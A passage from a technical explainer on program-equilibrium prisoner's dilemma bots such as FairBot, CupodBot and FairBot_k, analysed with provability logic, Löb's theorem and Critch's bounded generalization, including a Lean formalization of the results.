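If a program tests how its opponent plays against a third program, we compute the match against the third program first and use its row. TrollBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. For its match with FairBot, we use the row we already have for "FairBot cooperates with DefectBot", which is true at level 0 only. Putting a □ in front gives TrollBot's move, which is cooperation at levels 0 and 1 only. Another □ gives FairBot's reply, which is cooperation at levels 0, 1 and 2 only. Both defect, but it takes PA+3 to prove that FairBot does. Arbital leaves TrollBot's match against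 itself as an exercise. TrollBot's cooperation with DefectBot is □⊥, so its cooperation with itself is □□⊥. This is false from level 2 onwards, so TrollBot defects against itself.

### Why the table gives the right answer

The levels are the "possible worlds" of provability logic, the branch of logic that studies □. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* compares models made of these worlds to truth tables. Each level assigns truth values to statements about provability in a way that PA can't rule out, much as each row of a truth table assigns truth values to simple statements.

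At level 0, PA is inconsistent, so it proves everything. We don't believe PA is inconsistent, but PA can't refute this, because it can't prove its own consistency. At level 1, □⊥ is false but □□⊥ is true, so PA is consistent but proves that it is inconsistent. PA can't refute this case either.

The derivability conditions hold in the table, including D3, □P → □□P. If □P is true at some level, then P is true at every lower level. □P is therefore true at each of those lower levels too, so □□P is true at the original level.

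Löb's theorem also holds in the table, where it follows by induction and is much easier to believe than as a claim about proofs. Suppose □P → P is true at every level. At level 0, □P is true, so P is true. Then □P is true at level 1, so P is true there, and so on upwards.

So whatever these principles let PA prove about a match is true at every level. The converse, that PA proves every match statement that is true at every level, is harder to prove. It relies on a theorem that every statement built only from □, ⊥ and words such as "and" and "not" is equivalent to some combination of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on. Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, counts this theorem among the oldest results of provability logic.

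The same theorem explains why the settled value is the actual one. If PA is sound, no level matches the real world exactly, because □⊥, □□⊥ and all the longer versions are false in reality, while each level makes some of them true. But level 1 makes □⊥ false, level 2 also makes □□⊥ false, and so on. Any one match depends on only finitely many of these statements, so a high enough level makes all the ones it depends on false, as they are in reality, and the moves at that level are the real moves.

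### Why mutual defection is not a second solution

Suppose two programs could condition their moves directly on each other's moves, without using proofs. Let A mean that player 1 cooperates and B that player 2 cooperates. If each cooperates exactly when the other does, then A ↔ B, which has two solutions (both true or both false). If player 2 instead does the opposite of player 1, then A ↔ B and B ↔ ¬A, which have no solution. When there are several solutions or none, the programs can't compute their moves from these definitions alone. Barasz and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal by Wiebe van der Hoek, Cees Witteveen and Michael Wooldridge, who looked for strategies that fit each other in this way.

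Putting a □ in front removes the difficulty, because the formula A ↔ □B makes A's value at each level depend only on B's values at lower levels. Level 0 has no lower levels, so its values are fixed. They determine the values at level 1, and so on, which leaves only one way to fill in the table. Writing "false" for both players throughout fails in the first column, where □B is true and so A must be true.

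This also works for the pair that had no solution when the conditions used plain truth instead of provability. Let player 1 be FairBot, and let player 2 cooperate exactly when PA proves that player 1 defects. The formulas are now A ↔ □B and B ↔ □¬A. At level 0 both players cooperate. At level 1 FairBot still cooperates but player 2 defects. From level 2 onwards both defect, so the outcome of the match is mutual defection.

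The general result is the uniqueness theorem for fixed points, which Barasz and colleagues take from the logician Per Lindström. Let φ(p) be a formula in which p occurs only inside □. If PA proves both X ↔ φ(X) and Y ↔ φ(Y), then PA proves X ↔ Y.

For a FairBot facing its copy, φ(p) is □p. The sentence H, "FairBot(FairBot) = C", is a solution because PA can prove H ↔ □H from FairBot's code. Any trivially true statement ⊤, such as 0 = 0, is also a solution, since PA proves both ⊤ and □⊤. So PA proves H ↔ ⊤, and therefore proves H.

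Mutual defection is not a solution, although it seemed to fit FairBot's definition just as well. FairBot's code makes H ↔ □H a theorem of PA, not merely a truth, so for ⊥ to be a solution, PA would have to prove ⊥ ↔ □⊥. This equivalence is true, since a contradiction is false and has no proof in PA, which is why mutual defection looked possible. But PA can't prove it, because it is equivalent to PA's consistency.

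### Changing the rule

Small changes to FairBot's formula can have large effects. In the table below, Q means "the opponent cooperates with this program", and each cell gives the row program's move first.

| Cooperates if and only if | Against its copy | Against FairBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □Q (FairBot) | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D |
| ¬□¬Q (CupodBot) | D, D | C, D | C, C | D, D |
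| □Q ∧ ¬□⊥ | D, D | D, D | C, C | D, D |
| □□Q | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D |
| ¬□Q | C, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |

Two CupodBots defect, as already shown with Löb's theorem. In their table, every □ statement is true at level 0, so both defect there, and the same happens at every later level. Cooperation is therefore "false" at every level for both players, whereas it is "true" at every level for two FairBots.

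The outcome of FairBot's match with CupodBot is less obvious. Let A be the statement that FairBot cooperates and B the statement that CupodBot cooperates. Then A ↔ □B and B ↔ ¬□¬A.

| FairBot against CupodBot | Level 0 | Level 1 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| □B | true | false | false |
| A (FairBot cooperates) | true | false | false |
| □¬A | true | false | false |
| B (CupodBot cooperates) | false | true | true |

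FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so FairBot earns 3 and CupodBot earns 0. Neither program finds the proof it is searching for. FairBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot cooperates only when there is no proof that FairBot defects, and PA can't prove that no such proof exists. CupodBot searches for a proof that FairBot defects, but FairBot defects only when there is no proof that CupodBot cooperates, and PA can't prove that either. Each program therefore makes its default move, which is to defect for FairBot and to cooperate for CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues reach the same outcome for versions with a limit on proof length.

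PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because PA can't prove its own consistency. The third program, □Q ∧ ¬□⊥, looks like a sensible repair. It cooperates only if PA is consistent and there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. PA does prove that this program defects against DefectBot, because ¬□⊥ is false at level 0 and □Q is false at every later level. Since PA is consistent, one might expect the extra condition to make no other difference.

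The new condition, that PA is consistent, destroys cooperation between copies. It makes both programs defect at level 0, so □Q is false for both at level 1 and at every level after that. PA can also prove that they defect. Löb's theorem requires □H → H, which the original code gave. The new code gives only "if □H and PA is consistent, then H", and PA can't remove the second condition. Adding a true condition to a program can therefore change what it does if PA can't prove the condition.

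The modified program also fails to reach mutual cooperation with an ordinary FairBot. At level 0, FairBot cooperates and the modified program doesn't. At level 1 they swap, and from level 2 onwards both defect. The modified program still cooperates with CooperateBot, but PA can't prove that it does. The modified program is the simplest member of a family that Barasz and colleagues call WaitFairBot, whose later members require more and more consistency statements before they cooperate. Barasz and colleagues report, without giving the full proof, that if a modal agent defects against DefectBot, there is a point in the family beyond which it doesn't reach mutual cooperation with any member.

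The program □□Q cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. When two copies play each other, their cooperation is true at every level, as it is for two FairBots. Against DefectBot, the formula for its cooperation is □□⊥, which is true only at levels 0 and 1. Proving that it defects therefore takes PA+2, whereas PA+1 is enough for FairBot. PrudentBot, from the 2014 paper, cooperates only if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot, so it cooperates with FairBot but not with □□Q.

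A comment on the 2026 post *Is there only one FairBot?* works out how much freedom there is in designing such programs. It considers formulas that test only the opponent's move against the program itself and have no □ inside another □. If the program must also never cooperate with an opponent that defects against it, only four formulas remain, up to equivalence:

- ⊥, which is DefectBot;
- □⊥, which cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, and so in fact always defects;
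- □Q ∧ ¬□⊥, the failed repair;
- □Q, FairBot itself.

Of these, only FairBot cooperates with its copy. Once we allow a □ inside another □, FairBot has company, such as □□Q.

The last row of the table, ¬□Q, comes from an example in Arbital's article. This program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. It is a terrible program to submit, since it defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with DefectBot. Yet two copies of it cooperate, so cooperating with a copy is not enough to make a program good. At level 0 both copies defect, so from level 1 onwards neither has a proof of the other's cooperation, and both cooperate. This result doesn't depend on Löb's theorem, and PA can't prove that the two copies cooperate.

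Arbital uses this program's match against FairBot to show how to compute a result, and the table helps catch a mistake in the calculation. The program's cooperation with FairBot reduces to the formula ¬□□⊥. Arbital calls this formula false, but it is false only at levels 0 and 1 and true at every higher level, so the program cooperates. The article is still right in its final answer that FairBot defects.

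### When the order of the search matters

All of these programs depend on whether a proof exists, not on when the search finds it, and □ can express only whether a proof exists. Suppose we write a program that searches simultaneously for proofs that its opponent cooperates and proofs that its opponent defects. It stops at the first proof it finds and makes the move it has proved its opponent will make. If it finds neither kind, it defects.

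This program has an advantage over FairBot. Against DefectBot, it finds a short proof that DefectBot defects, then stops and defects. This run is finite, so PA can prove that the program defects by checking each step, without assuming that PA is consistent.

Against a copy, however, □H → H no longer follows directly from the code. Even if there is a proof that the copy cooperates, the program cooperates only if its search doesn't find a proof of defection first. If PA is consistent, the two proofs can't both exist, but PA can't prove its own consistency. The table doesn't help either, because it can't express that one proof comes before another.

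The order of the search can then decide the outcome. Suppose the programmer adds a long first stage in which the program examines only proofs of cooperation. PA can prove that if this stage contains a proof of the copy's cooperation, the program cooperates, because it cannot find a proof of defection first. If the stage is long enough, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that it contains such a proof, so the copies cooperate. If the programmer reserves the first stage for proofs of defection instead, the copies defect by the same reasoning.

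PA proves that one version cooperates with its copy and that the other defects against its copy. These results don't contradict each other. The search order is part of the source code, so the two versions are different programs. The version that searches for proofs of cooperation first also keeps the advantage against DefectBot, since it searches for proofs of defection after the first stage ends.

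A comment under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes a similar design with a "quant" and a "manager". The quant searches for proofs in an unknown random order and writes reports, and the manager acts on the first report to arrive. We could find the outcome for any particular order by running the program. To prove that the program makes the same move whatever the order, we again have to assume consistency, so that the search can't produce two conflicting reports.

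### Checking the results by computer

Filling in these tables is mechanical, and two of the 2014 authors wrote a program to do it. The group used the program to check the results in their paper. It only has to work through the levels until the moves stop changing. It doesn't search for proofs in PA, which could take forever.

Such a program still relies on the theory of modal agents. The ModalAgents part of Berns's Lean library, *Formalized Agent Foundations*, formalizes this theory. Duclaux and colleagues describe it as the closest work to their own formalization of programs with a limit on proof length.

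## Showing that FairBot cannot be exploited

FairBot earns 0 only if it cooperates while its opponent defects. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no opponent can cause this outcome. DefectBot is trivially unexploitable because it never cooperates. It is less obvious that FairBot is unexploitable, because it cooperates with many programs that its author has never seen.

### The argument

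Let X be any program and let P be the sentence "X(FairBot) = C".

1. Suppose FairBot cooperates with X.
2. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves P, so PA proves P.
3. PA is sound, so P is true.
4. P states that X cooperates with FairBot, so X cooperates.

This argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, and it makes no assumption about X's code.

If X defects, P is false, so a sound system has no proof of P of any length. FairBot's search therefore fails, and FairBot defects. This holds however far FairBot searches, so FairBot_k is unexploitable for every k, as Duclaux and colleagues proved and checked in Lean.

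The same reasoning applies to any program that cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, such as PrudentBot. With one more step, it also applies to CIMCIC, which cooperates if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When CIMCIC cooperates, it has found a proof of that sentence, so the sentence is true. Since CIMCIC is cooperating, its opponent cooperates too.

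### Two opponents that defect

Against DefectBot, P is the false sentence "DefectBot(FairBot) = C". A sound system can't prove it, so FairBot defects and each player earns 1, as the table in the previous section showed.

A more devious opponent cooperates with everyone except FairBot:

```
SnubBot(X):
    if X is FairBot's source code:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Barasz and colleagues use programs like SnubBot to show that no program can do best against every opponent, since somebody can always write an opponent that singles it out. SnubBot cooperates with CooperateBot, CliqueBot and even DefectBot, but those results don't affect FairBot's choice. FairBot tries to prove that SnubBot cooperates when given FairBot's own source code. SnubBot defects against that code, so there is no proof, and FairBot defects. If we add a comment to FairBot's code, SnubBot no longer recognises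 it and cooperates. The altered FairBot finds a proof of this and cooperates too.

FairBot is safe because it looks for a proof about its own match. JustBot, another program from the 2014 paper, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. JustBot and FairBot have the same formula, so no modal agent can treat them differently. But suppose an opponent cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot. PA proves that this opponent cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it. The opponent defects against JustBot because JustBot's source code is different from FairBot's.

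### When consistency is enough

In step 3 we assumed that everything PA proves is true, but a weaker assumption is enough. Levine assumes only that PA proves nothing false about the programs' outputs. For many opponents we can assume even less.

Suppose X halts and returns D when run on FairBot's source code. The run is finite, so PA can prove step by step that X returns D. PA also proves that a program returns only one move on a given input, so it proves "not P". If PA is consistent, it therefore has no proof of P, and FairBot defects.

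Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, apply the same reasoning to software safety. Suppose a theory proves that a program never does some forbidden thing, and the program does it anyway. The theory can then also prove that the program does it, because the run up to that point is finite and can be checked step by step, so the theory is inconsistent. Consistency is therefore enough to guarantee that a program proved safe never does the forbidden thing.

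This explains a small discrepancy in the sources. The 2014 paper assumes that PA is sound, while the forum post in which Barasz and colleagues announced their results assumes only that the proof system is consistent. The post describes a FairBot with a limit on proof length, and consistency is enough when both programs always halt.

If an opponent's proof search has no limit, it may never end. We then count the search as a failure, and the opponent makes its default move. CupodBot cooperates by default and defects only after finding a proof, so its defection would leave a finite record, and the consistency of PA is still enough to show that it can't exploit FairBot. FairBot and TrollBot defect by default, so they defect when a search never succeeds, and no finite record shows that it never will. PA may then be unable to prove "not P", in which case it could prove P, even though P is false,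 and still be consistent.

### A FairBot with a false axiom

To see this go wrong, let FairBot use PA with the added axiom □⊥, "PA is inconsistent", the earlier example of a consistent but unsound system. Let the opponent be a program that cooperates only if it finds a contradiction in PA:

```
ContradictionBot(X):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "0 = 1":
        return C
    else:
        return D
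```

FairBot now searches for proofs in the enlarged system, with the following result:

1. The new axiom states that PA proves a contradiction, so the enlarged system proves that PA proves 0 = 1.
2. It also proves, from ContradictionBot's code, that ContradictionBot returns C if PA proves 0 = 1.
3. It therefore proves that ContradictionBot cooperates with FairBot, and FairBot cooperates.
4. In reality PA is consistent, so ContradictionBot's search never succeeds, and it defects.

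FairBot earns 0 and ContradictionBot earns 3. No contradiction arises in the enlarged system. It can verify that none of the first million, or first billion, candidate proofs is a proof of 0 = 1. But its axiom states only that some proof of 0 = 1 exists, and no finite check refutes that.

Other opponents can exploit this FairBot too. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, so the false axiom implies that every search for a PA proof succeeds. FairBot will therefore cooperate with any program that cooperates when such a search succeeds. TrollBot, for example, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. The enlarged system proves that TrollBot's search succeeds and hence that TrollBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates. But this FairBot defects against DefectBot, because DefectBot halts and the enlarged system is consistent. TrollBot therefore finds no proof, defects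 and earns 3.

This same FairBot and a FairBot using PA+1 cooperated with each other, so two programs can cooperate even if a third program can exploit one of them.

An ordinary FairBot defects against ContradictionBot because PA doesn't prove □⊥. This is also a stronger assumption than consistency, since a consistent system can prove its own inconsistency, as the enlarged system does. Levine's narrower condition rules this out, and we can't weaken it further for opponents that are ordinary programs. If PA proved that some search succeeds when it actually runs forever, a program could exploit FairBot by running that search and cooperating only if it succeeds.

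If the system is inconsistent, FairBot can be exploited. Suppose the system proves both "0 = 1" and "not 0 = 1". It can then prove "0 = 1 or DefectBot cooperates" from the first statement, and this together with the second proves that DefectBot cooperates. The same steps work for any opponent, so FairBot cooperates with everyone, like CooperateBot.

### Why PA cannot certify FairBot's safety

Step 3 of the safety argument goes from "PA proves P" to P. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because we take the step ourselves, outside PA. The theorem limits what can be proved inside PA, which proves □P → P only when it also proves P.

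PA can prove that an opponent X doesn't exploit FairBot exactly when FairBot cooperates with X. FairBot cooperates with X exactly when □P is true, so X exploits FairBot exactly when □P is true and P is false. The sentence □P → P therefore states that X doesn't exploit FairBot. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this sentence only if it proves P, and then FairBot and X both cooperate. For DefectBot, proving the sentence would amount to proving PA's own consistency. So PA can't prove the general statement that no program exploits FairBot.

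PA proves an implication of this form for two FairBots, □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), because their code makes them cooperate if there is a proof that they both cooperate. DefectBot's code makes it defect regardless of what PA proves.

Stronger systems help, but they have limits. As a comment under *Is there only one FairBot?* notes, we can't prove that a program is unexploitable unless we can prove that it defects against DefectBot. PA+1 can't prove this about the program □□Q from the previous section, so it can't prove that □□Q is unexploitable. PA+1 does prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but it still can't prove that FairBot is unexploitable, as a table for FairBot's match with ContradictionBot shows.

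| FairBot against ContradictionBot | Level 0 | Level 1 | Later levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContradictionBot cooperates (□⊥) | true | false | false |
| FairBot cooperates (□□⊥) | true | true | false |

At level 1, FairBot cooperates and ContradictionBot defects. PA+1 rules out only level 0, so it can't exclude this outcome. PA+2 can exclude it, but PA+2 can't prove that FairBot is safe against an opponent whose formula is □□⊥, which exploits FairBot at level 2. If the opponent's formula has another □, PA+3 fails too, and so on. FairBot is safe against every opponent, but no system in this series proves it.

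The general trust in PA has to come from outside this series. Duclaux and colleagues distinguish the system in which the programs search for proofs from the ordinary mathematics in which we reason about those programs. In ordinary mathematics, we can argue that PA is sound because its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules lead only from truths to truths. PA can't reproduce this argument, because its language can't define truth for all of its own sentences.

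The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes a situation in which a program itself would need such trust. Program A must be certain that program B will behave helpfully, and B acts on whatever it proves. A would have to prove that B's theorems are true, which Löb's theorem prevents if both use the same system. FairBot avoids this obstacle because only the person who submits it has to trust PA. Its code just checks whether P has a proof and then acts, without needing a proof that PA is sound. If FairBot first had to find a proof in PA that PA is consistent, it would never cooperate with anyone.

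That person would gain little from a proof in PA that PA is consistent anyway, since an inconsistent system also proves its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove that PA is consistent, but as Kang and Kim point out, we then have to trust the stronger theory. They see the benefit of formal proof as letting us rely on a single assumption about a theory that logicians have studied for a century, instead of a separate assumption about each program. FairBot's author likewise has to decide once whether to trust PA, instead of deciding whether to trust each opponent.

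### What the guarantee leaves open

Even if PA is sound, the program that checks FairBot's proofs may have a bug that lets it accept a text that isn't a proof in PA. Kang and Kim stress that a sound theory doesn't guarantee a sound checker, or the reverse.

This happened to Lean in July 2026, according to the developers' account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a conjecture about whole numbers, produced with help from AI. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False, Lean's standard contradiction, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a proof of False yields a proof of any statement. Lean's release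 notes (2026) confirm that the kernel could accept "a proof of False, or any other theorem".

A FairBot that relied on this kernel and searched far enough would find a text that the kernel wrongly accepts as a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Nobody would have to plant it, because FairBot tries every text in turn. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, anyone who reviewed Kumar's proof could tell that it was cheating, but nobody reviews the proofs that FairBot finds.

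FairBot could also require a second, independently written checker to accept the proof. This would help, but it might not be enough. An external checker called nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one. Lean's release notes report that Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both.

The guarantee also depends on the opponent running the code it showed. Suppose a player shows CooperateBot's source code but runs DefectBot. FairBot finds a correct proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so it cooperates and earns 0. PA and the checker worked correctly, but the proof was about a program that didn't play. Barasz and colleagues call the "perfectly reliable exchange of source code" an artificial feature of the game. A milder version of the problem arises if the code is genuine but the machine running it allows something the formal description omits, such as a message from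 the opponent's owner during the match. Partial knowledge of the opponent's code can also break the guarantee.

Finally, being unexploitable only means that FairBot never earns 0. It still earns 2 against CooperateBot, where defecting would have earned it 3.

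## Giving FairBot a limit on proof length

Nobody could run the unlimited FairBot, whose search never ends when there is no proof to find. FairBot_k gives up after examining all texts of at most k characters:

```
FairBot_k(X):
    for each text of at most k characters:
        if the text is a proof of "X(FairBot_k) = C":
            return C
    return D
```

The notation □_k P stands for the arithmetical sentence "P has a proof of at most k characters". Critch counts characters instead of lines because a three-line proof may contain a line too long for any computer to store.

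If k is too small, FairBot_k can't find the proofs it needs to cooperate. No proof that CooperateBot cooperates fits into 10 characters, so FairBot_10 defects against CooperateBot, and two copies of FairBot_10 defect against each other. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough to prove what DefectBot returns. It is harder to determine how large k must be for two copies of FairBot_k to cooperate, because raising k allows longer proofs but also lengthens the search that those proofs are about.

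### Why the earlier proof needs repair

The proof for two unlimited FairBots used Löb's theorem and an auxiliary sentence ψ. One step was □ψ → □P, which says that a proof of ψ provides a proof of P, the statement that both programs cooperate. The proof of P contains the proof of ψ plus more lines, so it is longer. FairBot_k acts only on proofs of at most k characters. If we allow k characters for the proof of ψ, the proof of P may be too long for FairBot_k to examine, so the argument no longer works.

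A worse problem is that Löb's theorem becomes false if we fix one value of k and replace □ by □_k. Take k = 1,000 and let P be 0 = 1. PA can check every text of up to 1,000 characters and confirm that none proves 0 = 1. It therefore proves "if 0 = 1 has a proof of at most 1,000 characters, then 0 = 1", yet it doesn't prove 0 = 1. No finite check could do this for the unlimited □. A bounded version of the theorem has to rule out such checks, and Critch's does so by treating all values of k at once. A single proof of fixed length must then cover every k, which it can't do by checking a finite list of texts.

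The sentences in these proofs also have to mention k. PA's usual notation writes 5 as 0′′′′′, so k alone takes more than k characters. Critch therefore assumes a system that writes numbers in binary, where a million takes 20 digits and k takes about log k (logarithms here are to base 2).

### Critch's bounded theorem

Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two copies of FairBot_k cooperate", and let f(k) be a computable limit on proof length. Suppose the system proves, for all k at once,

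□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k).

If f grows fast enough, there is a threshold k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for all k above k̂. Critch called this the parametric bounded Löb theorem in 2016 and published the journal version as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019).

How fast f must grow depends on how long a proof the system needs to show that another proof exists. Let E(n) be a length that always suffices to prove that a given sentence has a proof of at most n characters, if it has one. Critch requires that, for every constant c, f(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of E(c·log k).

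Some condition like this is necessary. In many systems a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and p(k) contains the digits of k. If f(k) were half the number of those digits, no proof of p(k) could fit within the limit, whatever p was. The system could prove this, so the hypothesis of the theorem would hold automatically, even if p(k) were "k is not equal to k". Critch and colleagues, restating the theorem in 2022, require only that f(k) exceed some positive multiple of log k. That looks too weak, because the f in this example satisfies it. Their results are unaffected, since they use f(k) = k or f(k) = k/2.

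### What each step costs

The derivability conditions D1 to D3 return here with lengths attached.

- **Combining proofs.** If "P → Q" has a proof of a characters and P has a proof of b characters, then Q has a proof of a + b + c characters. The constant c doesn't depend on P or Q, because Critch lets proofs abbreviate long sentences.
- **Applying a general result.** If the system proves in N characters that something holds for every k, it can prove it for one particular k in about 2N + log k characters. Only the log k, which pays for writing the number, grows with k.
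- **Proving that a proof exists.** If P has a proof of n characters, the system can prove that fact in E(n) characters. Critch argues that coding a proof as a number and checking its lines both take space proportional to its length. He therefore expects E(n) to be a constant multiple of n in real theorem provers, though his theorem doesn't require this.

### The proof

The proof needs two more limits, both smaller than f(k). Proofs of the auxiliary formula ψ(k) get g(k) characters. Proofs that ψ(k) *has* such a proof get h(k) characters. Critch extends the diagonal lemma to formulas with a parameter, which gives a single formula ψ such that, for every k,

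ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)).

In words, ψ(k) is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". In the table, g, h and f stand for g(k), h(k) and f(k).

| Line | For all large enough k, the system proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ(k) → (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | line 1 has a proof of length about log k | applying a general result |
| 3 | □_g ψ(k) → (□_h □_g ψ(k) → p(k) has a proof of length g + h + about log k) | combining proofs, twice |
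| 4 | □_g ψ(k) → (□_h □_g ψ(k) → □_f p(k)) | that length is below f |
| 5 | □_g ψ(k) → □_h □_g ψ(k) | E(g) is below h |
| 6 | □_g ψ(k) → □_f p(k) | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □_f p(k) → p(k) | hypothesis of the theorem |
| 8 | □_g ψ(k) → p(k) | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ψ(k) | diagonal lemma, from line 8 |
| 10 | □_g ψ(k) | applying a general result, from line 9 |
| 11 | p(k) | lines 8 and 10 |

("About log k" means at most a constant multiple of log k, once k is large.)

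Apart from the lengths, this is the earlier proof of Löb's theorem. Treating all k at once matters in line 10. Lines 1 to 9 form one text of some fixed length N that proves ψ(k) for every large k. Proving ψ(k) for a particular k then takes about 2N + log k characters, and g(k) eventually exceeds that.

The limits must therefore satisfy three requirements for large k: E(g) is below h, g + h plus a multiple of log k is below f, and 2N + log k is below g. Critch meets them by taking g to be the geometric mean of log k and the largest n for which E(n) stays within f(k), and h to be the geometric mean of E(g) and f(k).

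Suppose that f(k) = k and, as an invented figure, E(n) = 10n. At k = 1,000,000, g is about 1,400 characters and h about 119,000, which leaves plenty of room below k. But 2N + log k has to fit into those 1,400 characters, and N is the length of the whole argument up to line 9. If N were a million, k would have to be around 10^12. With the simpler choices g = k/40 and h = k/4, a k of about 80 million would be enough. The geometric means make the general proof short, but the threshold they give can be far higher than necessary.

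The system also has to prove the inequalities between the limits, because they appear inside its own proofs. It isn't enough for them to be true. Levine calls the property Critch's theorem requires here "internal domination", and lists establishing it for a specific system as part of an open problem.

### Applying it to FairBot_k

Let p(k) be "FairBot_k(FairBot_k) = C" and let f(k) = k. As in the unlimited case, □_k p(k) → p(k) follows from the program's code, and the system can prove this for all k at once, with k left as a variable. Since k outgrows every multiple of log k, Critch's theorem applies (assuming his estimate of E), and the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The proof for a particular k consists of a fixed text plus about log k characters, so for large k it fits within the limit, and both copies find a proof and cooperate.

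For two separately written FairBots with the same limit, p(k) becomes A ∧ B, "both cooperate". Deriving A from a proof of A ∧ B takes a few extra lines, so if the proof of A ∧ B used all k characters, the resulting proof of A would exceed the limit. Setting f(k) = k/2 leaves room for those lines once k is large. Critch and colleagues use the same technique to show that two copies of CIMCIC cooperate, and that CIMCIC and FairBot_k cooperate.

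If one program's limit is a million and its opponent's is a number with ten million digits, the first program can't write down its opponent's limit, let alone prove anything about it. Critch therefore adds an allowance that grows with the length ℓ of the opponent's source code, so that a program with limit k examines proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) characters. He calls a program G-fair if the system proves that it cooperates whenever a proof of its opponent's cooperation fits within this larger limit. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once both their limits exceed a threshold, however far apart the limits are. With a linear E, an allowance of 7ℓ² is enough. Plain FairBot_k has no allowance, so this result doesn't cover two FairBots whose limits differ enormously.

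### An illustrative threshold

As an invented example, suppose the proof that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate takes 1,000,000 + 1,000·log k characters. The first term is for fixed text, and the second is for writing out k in binary a thousand times.

| k | Length of the proof | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,019,932 | no |
| 1,020,000 | 1,019,960 | yes |
| 2,000,000 | 1,020,932 | yes |
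| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,039,863 | yes |

The proof first fits when the limit k is about 1.02 million. Raising k from a million to a trillion adds only 20,000 characters to the proof, which is why the theorem guarantees cooperation for every k above the threshold.

### A proof can exist and still be out of reach

FairBot_k's definition depends only on whether a short enough proof exists, but running the program means searching for one. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, there are 32^1000 = 2^5000 texts of exactly 1,000 characters, a number with about 1,500 digits. A computer testing a billion billion texts every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36 of them. The proof in the example above is a thousand times longer than these texts.

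Critch and colleagues acknowledge that searching for proofs in alphabetical order is very inefficient. They expect real implementations to use the search heuristics of existing theorem provers, although a programmer could also put the right proof first. They leave it as an open problem to build FairBot_k with such heuristics and test whether two copies halt and cooperate on an ordinary home computer, and they conjecture that the copies would. The more the two implementations differ, the slower the verification is likely to be.

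Reordering the search helps only when there is a proof to find. Against DefectBot, FairBot_k has to check every text of up to k characters before it defects, whatever the order. A practical version would need some way to stop early, such as the parallel search for proofs of defection described earlier. If it gave up after an hour instead, it might miss a proof that exists, and we would have to redo the argument for cooperation to cover the new program.

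### The theorem in a specific system

Critch's theorem covers any system that satisfies certain assumptions about efficiency. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved in Lean that the argument works in a specific system, PA with two extra symbols, one for each move. They define the length of a proof as the number of symbols in it.

The hardest part concerned E(n), which Critch and colleagues had assumed to be at most a constant multiple of n. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. That is enough, because the argument needs E only for proofs whose length is at most some power of log k, and k eventually exceeds every fixed power of log k. However, k stays above (log k)^16 only once it reaches about 3.5 × 10^32. FairBot_k may not need such a large k, since the polynomial is only an upper bound and the real proofs may be much shorter.

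The formalization took about two months and has about 159,000 lines of Lean, 96,000 of them for the step that establishes this bound. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements of the theorems, and language models from Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable families wrote most of the code. Lean checks every step, so a reader doesn't have to trust the models. A reader still has to check that ten basic definitions, such as those of proof length and of what a program plays, mean what they should.

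An earlier version, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, appeared at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. It covered nine programs, and people wrote its proofs by hand. An automated pipeline then reproved, without help, 40 of the 45 results about pairs of programs. By November, the models were writing most of the formalization, and the main table had grown to twelve programs.

Duclaux and colleagues prove what each program does rather than running it, because the searches would take far too long. To show that a search fails because the statement is false, they use the soundness argument from the previous section. When they need a proof to exist, they usually show that there is one without writing it out. For CooperateBot, they show that "CooperateBot cooperates" holds in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. Gödel's completeness theorem then guarantees a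 proof but doesn't give its length. So they know that FairBot_k cooperates with CooperateBot, and with its own copy, for all sufficiently large k, but they don't compute how large k must be.

The rest of the open problem Levine poses is to find an explicit threshold for two copies. He suggests starting with a weak system and two given programs, and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

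### FairBot_k against CupodBot

The table method showed that unlimited FairBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. Whether the same result holds when both programs have the limit k was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their system.

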